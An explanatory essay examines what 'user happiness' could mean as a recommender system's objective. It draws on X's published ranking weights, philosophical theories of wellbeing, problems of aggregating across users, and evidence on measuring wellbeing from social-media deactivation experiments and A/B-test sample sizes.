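# User happiness as a recommender system's cost function, and how to revise objectives against ethical principles

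## What is a recommender system's cost function?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Facebook's feed and the "For You" tab on X (formerly Twitter) are examples. The software scores each item and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Engineers build the system to make some number, called its objective, as large as possible. A cost function is the same number with its sign reversed, so they make it as small as possible instead. On most social feeds, the objective consists largely of predicted clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. Could engineers make users' happiness the objective instead?

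A large feed works in stages, and people choose what counts as good at nearly all of them, so there is no single line of code where someone could make user happiness the objective.

### How a feed comes together

X is the easiest platform to understand because it has published much of its ranking code. When a user opens the For You tab, the system first gathers candidate posts. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, described two main sources of candidates in the January version of the code. Thunder holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches everybody else's posts. It represents the user and each post as a list of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts. The system gathers a few thousand candidates and shows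 35 posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August version of the code. Later stages can only reorder the candidates gathered here, so changing their objectives can't surface a rewarding post that this stage missed.

A model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. X's model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and its input is the user's history of likes, replies and other actions. This recorded behaviour is called engagement. A platform can also ask some users about a post, for instance whether it was worth their time, and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

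The predictions then have to become one number. Most feeds do this with a value formula, a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that people at the company choose. For example, a like might have a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted like | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Predicted comment | 0.05 | 0.01 |
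| Predicted "worth your time" | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Score from likes and comments | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Score with "worth your time" added at weight 1 | 0.90 | 1.02 |

Post A might be a quarrel about politics and post B a good explanation of something. If only likes and comments count, A ranks first because its 5% chance of a comment adds 0.50 points, far more than all of B's predictions together. Adding the survey answer with a weight of 1 puts B first, even though the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. The order changes once the new weight passes 0.76, and an engineer can't determine from click data, however much there is, whether the weight should be above or below that point.

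The feed that users see still differs from the order of the scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists five adjustments that X makes after the sum:

- If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the system squeezes its score into a narrow band just above zero, so that it ranks below everything else.
- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
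- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%.
- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%.
- A last step trades some score for variety, so that similar posts don't crowd together.

The system may then move posts again so that advertisements sit next to suitable ones. These rules are as much a part of the objective as the weights are. X chose to accept some lost points for a more varied feed, using a multiplier.

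### Three meanings of "the objective"

People who say that an algorithm optimises engagement may be referring to how its models learn, the weights in its value formula, or the figure that managers check before launching a change.

Models learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong their predictions were. Log loss is a common choice for yes-or-no actions. Suppose a model predicts a 0.10 probability that a user will like a post. The loss is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30, if the user likes it, and −ln(0.90), or about 0.11, if the user scrolls past. Averaged over millions of posts, the loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities match what people do. This is what "cost function" usually means in machine learning. Reducing it improves only the accuracy of predictions, whether of likes or complaints, and doesn't specify which outcome is better.

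The weights on predicted user reactions determine what a recommender system optimizes for. A positive weight on comments makes a likely comment count toward showing a post, and a negative weight on reports makes a likely report count against showing it. The accuracy of the predictions doesn't affect whether those weights are wise.

Finally, companies decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a changed version of the product and compares them with the rest. A team that wants to raise the weight on comments from 10 to 12 might give 1% of users the new formula for a few weeks, then look at a headline metric, such as total time spent or retention (whether users come back to the product after a day, a week or longer). Retention is better suited to this test than to the value formula, because users see hundreds of posts before they come back or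 leave, and it is hard to tell how much any one post contributed. If the headline metric goes up, the team launches the change.

Over several years, the headline metric used to decide which changes to launch may matter more than any weight. A company could start with a large weight on "worth your time" and then launch only changes that raise retention. If tests showed that slightly lower weights raised retention, the weight would shrink with each launch, without anyone deciding to abandon it.

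Work at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, shows how much these levels can differ. In *Weight Coding*, Subbian (2026) had an AI agent directly edit the internal parameters of the site's image-search model. (Engineers also call these parameters "weights", but they are millions of learned numbers inside a model, unlike the handful of weights in a value formula.) The edits improved offline recall at ten, roughly how often the items that users went on to choose appear among the model's top ten, by up to 24%. In A/B tests on real users, the number of images people saved from that part of the search system rose by 8.4% to 10.7%. Better prediction therefore led to more engagement, though the gain was smaller. Neither metric was designed to measure whether the people who saved more images were any happier.

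People often speak loosely about what a recommender system optimizes, and researchers do too. Ziv Epstein, who co-wrote a Stanford study of X, said in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the site's feed algorithm is "optimized for engagement". X's code confirms that this is true of the value formula. The code doesn't show whether it is also true of X's launch decisions, because managers make those outside the ranking code, and Elon Musk, who controls the company, has named a different goal, "unregretted user-seconds". Companies' public statements of purpose are even further removed from what their systems optimize. Meta's *Ranking and Content* gives Facebook's goal as showing people posts that they find valuable. That goal has no effect on a feed until somebody turns "valuable" into a weight, a metric or a survey question whose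 answers the system predicts.

Happiness could enter in any of those three forms. Putting it in one of them would not put it in the others.

### The formula that X published

Twitter first released ranking code in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, relayed a former Facebook data scientist's reading of the code, in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that platforms change such weights often, and Twitter had already altered the file listing them once by the time that analysis appeared.

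On 20 January 2026 X published the code of a new system, which relies on the transformer described above and has almost no hand-written rules about content. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring*, a guide written for AI coding agents, reproduces the scoring function. Simplified, it reads:

score = FAVORITE_WEIGHT × P(like) + REPLY_WEIGHT × P(reply) + RETWEET_WEIGHT × P(repost) + … + offset

X published the names of the actions its model predicts but removed their weights. The code showed that a predicted report counted against a post, but not whether it counted as much as one like or a thousand. Sources also differ on the number of predicted actions. PPC Land first counted 15, the skills.sh guide lists 18, and a second PPC Land article (2026) gave 19. The second article also noted that clicks on outside links were not predicted, which has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. X also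 withheld its trained models, its training data and the code that ranks advertisements, although Musk had promised to release the advertising code. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media-research institute Leibniz-HBI, expressed doubt that a partial release would clarify much.

On 13 August, X published its working weights, its filters and the code that trains Phoenix, as Antipov (2026) reported for the Russian site SecurityLab in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The release made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The fullest list of weights, which the agency Foreground Digital (2026) copied from the code in *X published the real rules of reach*, agrees with Antipov's. X has kept changing the weights. Mick, a user who reads every release with an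 AI model's help, describes the code as of early December in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

| Predicted action | August 2026, from Foreground Digital | Early December 2026, from Mick |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Replying, where user and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
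| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, an ordinary reply or a quotation had a weight of 5, a repost 1, opening an outside link 0.2, and each predicted second of viewing 0.004. A visit to the author's profile did not count.

Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. But Social Media Today gave some of the weights as points "per action", and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Antipov reported that X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. Reports are also, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than likes. If they were exactly a thousand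 times less likely, the report term would subtract 0.234 points for every 0.5 points the like term adds, so the typical report penalty is smaller than the typical gain from likes.

According to a code comment that Foreground Digital describes, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how rarely it happens. Part of the 20 for a copied link is therefore a correction for rarity, and outsiders can't tell how much without knowing how often people copy links. This makes the table poor evidence of what X thinks a good post is.

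Likes and replies had weights of 0.5 and 5 in August, the same one-to-ten ratio as in the example of posts A and B, so X would also have ranked A above B, by 0.30 to 0.11. But if the model also gave A a half-percentage-point higher chance of a "not interested" tap, that would lower A's score by 0.216 points, enough to put B ahead. A formula made of engagement can therefore respond strongly to signs that a user is annoyed, but it has no positive counterpart to those signs. None of the twenty actions in Foreground Digital's list is an answer to a question about whether the post was good, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X sometimes places a survey at the twelfth position in the feed.

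Mick's record of the "not interested" weight is a rare public view of X adjusting its objective. The weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, two steps of exactly 10%, then to −53.07 in early November and −55.72 about a month later. Mick takes this to mean that X now penalizes authors more for boring or off-topic posts. That is true relative to most other terms, but X raised the weight on likes by a larger proportion over the same months, so a "not interested" tap now offsets about 79 equally probable likes, down from 86 in August.

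X can also change the objective without changing any weights. In November it added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and by early December the system was looking up those labels for the top 200 candidates each time it built a feed. According to X, predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of a post with the reply label. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force, but the public code is missing the last switch that would turn it on.

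## What could "user happiness" mean?

An engineer adding happiness to a formula like X's would first have to decide what the new term stands for. In everyday speech, happiness usually means a feeling, often a brief one. Philosophers prefer to speak of wellbeing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains as how well a person's life is going for that person. They disagree about what makes a life go well. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted their answers into three kinds that philosophers still use: pleasant experience, the fulfilment of desires, and a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

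Researchers who build recommender systems have mostly skipped this debate. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field justifies its systems by assuming that people are better off when they get what they prefer, but has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

The choice of theory affects what a feed should show. Suppose a user, Ana, has ten free minutes on a weekday evening. Her feed could show her comedy clips, a report on a local warehouse that cheats migrant workers of their pay, or a Portuguese lesson. She is tired and would tap the clips, but she hopes to move to Lisbon next year. The report would upset her.

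### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain and nothing else. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured an experience by its intensity and its duration, which makes the cost function easy to write down:

cost = −(pleasure minus pain, added up over every moment)

A feed that scores only Ana's mood during her ten minutes of watching would rank the clips first, the lesson second and the report last. A hedonist who also counts later pleasure might move the lesson up, because speaking Portuguese could bring her years of enjoyable conversations.

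Adding up moments, as Bentham proposed, also has the odd consequence that faint pleasure can outweigh a full human life if it lasts long enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a soul choosing between eighty years as a human and a life as a barely conscious oyster, which feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. By the same arithmetic, enough hours of mildly amusing video outweigh any evening with friends. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others. But if reading Shakespeare is better because it is nobler, then something besides pleasantness seems to matter, and an engineer would have to quantify it.

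The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that stimulates people's brains so that they believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, to be a certain sort of person and to be in contact with reality. In 1989 he added the case of a man who is happy because he doesn't know that his friends only pretend to admire his work and that his wife is unfaithful. A social feed could create a similar situation. If convincing bots posted adoring comments on Ana's holiday photos and she never found out, a cost function based on hedonism would count her added happiness as a gain and the deception as no loss.

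Hedonists reply that people's refusals to plug in are poor evidence about what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* collects the experiments. In a study by Weijers, 84% of participants wouldn't plug in, but about a third of those who refused ignored the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break. De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine, and only 13% chose to leave it for reality. Many people may prefer the life they already have. When Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had spent half her life plugged in, 55% chose pleasure over reality. All the participants were students and De Brigard's samples were small, but the results make it hard to treat the thought experiment as a quick refutation of hedonism.

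A feed tuned to good moods is more like a pill that Hindriks and Douven described in their study than like Nozick's experience machine. The pill makes people feel better without changing what they perceive. In the study, 53% of participants chose pleasure with the pill, compared with 29% with the machine, so people may mind a mood-lifting feed less than Nozick's argument suggests.

### Getting what one wants

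According to desire theorists, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Ana wants real admirers, so the bots do her no good even if she never learns about them. Economists adopted this view partly because pleasure is hard to measure, while people's choices seem to reveal their preferences. In the simplest version, each desire counts in proportion to its strength:

cost = −(strength of fulfilled desires minus strength of unfulfilled ones)

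A user's choices may not express the right kind of desire, even though platforms' enormous records of them make this function tempting. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher Chris Heathwood's argument that only genuine attraction to something counts, not a mere disposition to act. A user who keeps scrolling may have only the disposition.

Parfit uses an example of addiction to object to adding up desires. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose gives no pleasure, but going without it hurts, and you will always have plenty. Each morning adds another strong, fulfilled desire to the total, so by this measure the addiction has improved your life. An app that gave Ana an urge to check it every morning, and then let her check it, would raise her total in the same way.

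Parfit preferred to count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. On this view, Ana's preference not to have the habit decides the matter, no matter how many daily urges she has. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar distinction between short-term wishes and what people want their lives to be like overall.

Even a global preference can rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what those lives are like. Informed-desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. With that knowledge, Ana might rank the lesson first, the report second and the clips last.

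The usual counterexample, from John Rawls, is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her. Others conclude that wanting something doesn't make it good, and that people want to write novels, for example, because they already think novels are worth writing.

Desires also adjust to circumstances, and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Ingrid Robeyns surveys the debate in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's example was the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a hungry, ill and homeless person who has learned to expect little can still rank high on happiness or desire-fulfilment, so the problem affects hedonism too. Some empirical evidence comes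 from Tania Burchardt, who found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether British sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. But David Clark's review of development research found only limited support for the idea.

A feed could produce the same effect on a small scale. A user who has only ever seen celebrity gossip may rate it highly and ask for nothing else. A designer could try to count only the desires this user would have formed with wider experience, but that would overrule the desires she has. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that stricter requirements for which desires count invite such interference, and that highly idealised preferences can't guide a planner in practice. Serene Khader, who has studied adaptive preferences among deprived women, recommends talking with the people concerned before trying to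 change anything, because outsiders easily mistake a hard trade-off for a distorted preference. Such conversations are practical for a village project, but much harder for a feed with a billion users.

Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions* recommends this approach to platform designers, because a person's observable behaviour shows only part of what she could do. On this view, having the lesson available has some value even on evenings when Ana picks the clips.

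### A list of goods

Objective-list theorists name the goods directly. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, defends a list of six: close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. The cost function would be a weighted sum:

cost = −(w₁ × relationships + w₂ × knowledge + w₃ × achievement + …)

This looks like X's value formula, and someone again has to choose the weights. Reichlin doesn't supply them. He doesn't rank the goods by importance, and he lets people prioritize them differently.

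Critics object that such lists are arbitrary. Reichlin answers with a test of five conditions for a good: most people want it; those who get it enjoy it, even if they didn't want it before; the satisfaction lasts; people can come to see a benefit they had overlooked; and they miss it badly when they lose it. Critics also find it élitist to tell Ana that something is good for her when she neither wants nor enjoys it. Reichlin replies that most people come to value these goods once they experience them, and he accepts that a few never will.

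Parfit suggested a compromise in which knowledge, love or beauty benefits people only if they strongly want it. A cost function would then multiply each good's score by how much the person wants it, instead of adding up the goods as the plain list does. A lesson Ana had no interest in would score zero, however much it taught her.

Here are some made-up scores for her ten minutes:

| | Pleasure while viewing | What she wants now | What she would want if informed | Objective list |
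|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clips | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Portuguese lesson | 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Report on the warehouse | −4 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

The last column gives the clips 2 points for aesthetic experience, the lesson 3 for knowledge and 5 for achievement, and the report 7 for knowledge. It then counts knowledge double, so the report beats the lesson by 14 to 11. If all goods counted equally, the lesson would win by 8 to 7, and the report leads only when the weight on knowledge is above 1.25. Parfit's compromise can put the lesson ahead again. If Ana's interest in the clips, the lesson and the report is 1, 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying each weighted total by her interest gives 2, 6.6 and 5.6.

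A team that optimises users' reported mood has therefore sided with the hedonists, whether or not anyone on it has heard of them. A team that optimises taps has sided with the simplest desire theory. They could say that mood or taps are only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, but then they still have to decide what it is a proxy for. (Whether questionnaires can measure any of this accurately is a separate problem.)

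### What users would want on reflection

In 2019, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon brought the informed-desire view to recommender systems in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay for the effective altruism community. They proposed that feeds optimise more for what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. They suggested letting users describe long-term goals, such as getting fit or seeing friends more often, in ordinary language, and adjusting recommendations slightly to help. They also suggested a monthly summary of how users had split their time between, say, politics and entertainment. Users would then set the split they wanted, and the system would steer towards it. Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* describes a similar design from the research group Forethought, which aims for "long-term user endorsement".

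The proposal handles Ana's evening well if she wants to learn Portuguese and is just tired. It is less convincing when she doesn't want to, but the system predicts that she would if she were better informed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving people things they would want but don't want satisfies no actual desire. Anyone who says it benefits them has moved to an objective-list theory and is using imagined desires to find out what belongs on the list. The charge of élitism then applies to Vendrov and Nixon's feed as well.

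Commenters on the essay raised practical doubts. Considered judgements are expensive to collect, so a company would gather a few thousand and train a model to predict the rest. The model could be badly wrong about posts unlike any in its training data, and the people who supplied the judgements might differ from most users. People may also be bad at this kind of reflection. They might reject the "mindless fun" they in fact enjoy, and then stop using the product. Ana's clips, which have 3 points in the informed column, could be rejected in this way.

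Vendrov and Nixon suggested that a better recommender might aim partly for the user's desired emotional state, for instance by filtering out text that predictably makes people angry. They also explained how this could backfire. Some anger is warranted, such as anger at genocide or at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. A recommender that penalizes predicted anger will push an accurate report on an atrocity down the feed. It would also demote political positions that regularly upset people, even if nobody had decided to censor them. Vendrov and Nixon weren't sure whether this would be worse than feeds that promote outrage.

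The argument is strongest against hedonism. Nozick wrote that people want their important emotions to fit the facts, and if that's right, a calm Ana who never hears about the warehouse is missing something she would care about. The pill experiment gives some reason for doubt, since about half the participants preferred pleasure to appropriate feelings. An engineer can't make the system favour appropriate feelings just by choosing a better weight for anger, because a justified complaint and a malicious rumour may make Ana equally angry. To tell them apart, the system would have to assess whether the story is true and whether anger is a reasonable response to it.

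Ten years earlier, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) had proposed a more ambitious plan in *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*. They wanted recommenders to develop into "eudaemonic" systems, after the ancient Greek word for a flourishing life. A film site has data only about films, so it can't recommend a novel for the beach. Their system would combine linked public data about many parts of life with records of how different things affected each person's wellbeing. It would help people choose jobs, partners, books and restaurants. In its most ambitious form, it would detect signs of coming discontent and meet a need before the person felt it. People would take it on faith that its recommendations were best for them.

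This fits hedonism best of the three kinds of theory, because it would spare people the discomfort of wanting. A desire theorist would see little benefit in meeting a need that never becomes a desire. For Reichlin, autonomy is one of the six goods, and people give up some of it when they put their faith in an algorithm. Rodriguez and Watkins themselves describe flourishing as something people achieve by actively meeting their needs, which is hard to reconcile with software meeting those needs before people act. Nozick objected to his imaginary machines because they live people's lives for them.

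### Adding up a life, and adding up users

Even if we could measure Ana's wellbeing perfectly at each moment, we would still have to add it up over her life and add up the wellbeing of all users. These two sums raise different problems.

The timing of happiness within a life may matter. Nozick asked readers to compare two lives with the same total happiness, one that gets steadily happier and one that gets steadily less happy. He thought most people would choose the first, and would even give up some total happiness for it. The two lives would score the same in a feed that maximises total happiness. Still, it often makes sense to trade one moment of a life against another. Ana can give up ten minutes of comedy now because she is the one who will speak Portuguese later.

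Averaging happiness across users lets some people's gains offset other people's losses. Suppose a change to a feed raises wellbeing by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for 95 users and lowers it by 3 points for the other five. The gains total 19 points and the losses 15, so average wellbeing rises by 0.04 points and an A/B test would favour a launch. Some moral philosophers give priority to people who are badly off. If the five were already the least happy, and their losses counted double, the same change would score −11. More data on the hundred users would not settle whether the company should double those losses.

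Average happiness can also rise because unhappy users leave, without anyone becoming happier. If ten users score 4 and ninety score 7, the average is 6.7. If the ten unhappy users delete the app, the average rises to 7.

Real gains from recommendations are uneven too. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller list. Personalisation produced a substantial gain in consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, but some people gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is itself a desire-based measure, and it gives more weight to a desire when the person can pay more to fulfil it.

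Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend about 100 million person-years each year on services such as Facebook and YouTube. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually, though Vendrov had "very low confidence" that the numbers meant anything. The total would be the same whether every hour became slightly better or a small group escaped serious misery, but many people would think the second outcome far more urgent.

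A sum over users also leaves out people who don't use the product. Suppose a false rumour about a shopkeeper entertains thousands of users and ruins her business. If she isn't a user, her loss has a weight of zero. Counting users' desires wouldn't include her loss either, at least on Parfit's view. He imagined meeting a sick stranger, strongly wanting him to recover and never hearing of him again. Parfit argued that if the stranger is cured, that isn't good for the person who wished it. Similarly, the shopkeeper's ruin wouldn't be bad for users, even if most of them want her to be treated fairly.

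Harm to the shopkeeper should therefore count in the decision about what to show, but not in a measure of user wellbeing. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise everyone's wellbeing, has no reason to consider only users. Someone who thinks in terms of rights might forbid the feed to spread the rumour, however many people enjoy it. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) likewise lists legal and human rights, and public discourse and safety, as values for evaluating a recommender that are separate from users' wellbeing.

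The omission affects benefits too. The warehouse workers in Ana's city may never open the app, but they stand to gain the most if enough people read the report and complain, and none of the four columns in her table includes that gain.

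## Can wellbeing be measured well enough to steer a feed?

Questionnaires can show whether a large change in people's lives, such as a month without Facebook, makes them feel better. They are much worse at showing whether one ranking formula is better than another, and they can't show how a single video affected anyone. This is mainly because the effects are small, not because the questions are bad.

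### What the questionnaires ask

Psychologists have several instruments to offer, and each suits a different theory of wellbeing.

| Instrument | What it asks | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood sampling | "How do you feel right now?", at random times of day | Pleasure |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements about one's life as a whole | Getting what one wants |
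| PERMA Profiler | 23 questions, answered from 0 to 10, about several parts of a good life | A list of goods |
| Regret questions | Whether, looking back, the time was well spent | What one would want on reflection |

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which dates from 1985, has five statements, such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". The answers add up to a score between 5 and 35. The PERMA profiler covers positive emotion, engagement (being absorbed in what one is doing, not clicking), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. It also covers loneliness, health and negative emotions.

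Whether the comedy clips or the Portuguese lesson looked better for Ana would depend on how her wellbeing was measured. Mood sampling would probably favour the clips, while asking her the next morning what she regretted might favour the lesson. Her life satisfaction would almost certainly be the same either way.

### Does the question measure what it names?

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes reliability, whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, whether it captures what it is supposed to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

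A simple index in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) shows how researchers check both. It averages people's answers to three questions about how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. Answers were scored from 0 for "never" to 4 for "all of the time", with the scores for depression and anxiety reversed. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well answers to several questions agree, was just under 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The index also correlated as expected with other measures of mood. Both results support it as a measure of mood, but it leaves out friendship, knowledge and achievement, so anyone who accepts Reichlin's list of goods would call it a poor measure of wellbeing.

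The wording and context of a question can also shift the answers, and people tend to give answers that others would approve of. Answers about regret seem especially prone to this bias. Someone who enjoyed an hour of comedy may say she regrets it because she thinks she should.

Two people may answer honestly but use the scale differently. Ana might rate a good week 7, while Ben rates an equally good week 9. A constant difference like this does little harm in an A/B test, because random assignment puts similar numbers of low and high raters in both groups. It is also harmless when a system ranks posts for Ana alone, because subtracting two points from every post's score doesn't change their order.

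Stray and colleagues warn that demographic groups tend to answer the same question differently, which matters when a company compares groups of users. In the 2025 data, Republicans scored 0.48 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people's scores vary) higher than Democrats, and women scored 0.22 SD lower than men. A company that wanted to help its unhappiest users first would need to know how much of each gap reflected a difference in happiness rather than in how the groups answer.

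Adding up gains and losses also requires the steps on the scale to be equally large. Suppose a new ranking moves Ana from "sometimes" happy to "often" and Ben from "rarely" to "never". With scores from 0 to 4, her gain of 1 cancels his loss of 1. But if his loss is actually twice as large as her gain, the change does harm overall. The survey answers can't show whether the steps are equal.

A feed may change what people mean by their answers to wellbeing questions. A user who spends a month watching tours of beautiful kitchens may stop rating the conditions of her life as excellent, although nothing in her home has changed. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the tours may shift the standards of only the group that saw them.

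### What happened when people left Facebook and Instagram

The best evidence on how much social media affects wellbeing comes from experiments that paid people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid users $102 to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations relative to a control group. They watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised, so measuring wellbeing alone would have missed some of the changes. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and valued it less.

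The 2025 study repeated this before the 2020 presidential election, using Meta's own data and a sample about twenty times as large. Allcott and colleagues recruited people who used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for $25 a week. They offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Since both groups took part in a deactivation, their answers were less likely to differ just because one group felt part of an experiment.

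| Effect of the extra five weeks away | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Mood index | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Happier | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Less depressed | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Less anxious | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |
| Less time on the platform | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Less time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day | No clear change |

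The study had 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and after a correction for testing so many at once, only the Facebook effect on the mood index was statistically significant. That improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the 50th to the 52.4th percentile. It is 22% of the 0.27 SD average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. Seven earlier experiments averaged 0.11 SD, but they had far fewer participants, and the largest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from a study of 140 people.

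Some groups may have gained more. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the averages.

These results measure what people gained by replacing one activity with another. Participants who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the saved time on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The Instagram result therefore mostly compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, not with time away from screens. It also applies to individuals who left while their friends stayed, and the effect could be quite different if a whole school left together.

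Neither experiment isolated the effect of ranking. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses friends' posts, groups, comments and advertisements along with the algorithm that orders them. A better ranking could therefore improve mood by more than the 0.06 SD gained from leaving. Suppose half the posts in a feed together raised a user's mood by 0.20 SD and the other half lowered it by 0.26 SD. Leaving would improve her mood by 0.06 SD, while a feed that kept only the good half would improve it by 0.26 SD. But there is no evidence that the real effects are nearly this large. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative rankings on people's real feeds, found no detectable effect on wellbeing.

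### How many answers a test needs

Small effects require very large tests. Suppose a company compares two groups of *n* people each. By chance alone, the difference between their average scores will vary, with a typical size (the standard error) of √(2/n) SD. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. For that, the true effect *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 to clear the false-alarm threshold and 0.84 to clear it four times out of five. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

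n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

| Effect to detect | Size (SD) | Completed answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Average psychological intervention | 0.27 | 220 |
| Leaving Facebook | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| A large change to a feed (assumed) | 0.05 | 6,400 |
| A modest change to a feed (assumed) | 0.01 | 160,000 |
| A small adjustment of one weight (assumed) | 0.001 | 16 million |

If 5% of users reply, a company trying to detect an effect of 0.01 SD has to survey 3.2 million people in each group. A platform with a billion users could manage that, but one with ten million would have to survey nearly two-thirds of its users to test a single change.

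*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of experts from 15 platforms. It reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting between three days and three months. Companies often assign the same users to many tests independently, so one answer can count in several experiments. But every test of a modest change would still need 320,000 answers, and many would end before a slow effect on life satisfaction could appear.

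A company that collected fewer answers would launch mostly useless changes. Suppose it tests 10,000 changes, of which 500 raise wellbeing by 0.01 SD and the rest do nothing. With 160,000 answers in each group, it would find about 400 of the real improvements and mistake about 240 of the useless changes for improvements. With 16,000, it would find only about 70 of the real improvements and still make about 240 such mistakes.

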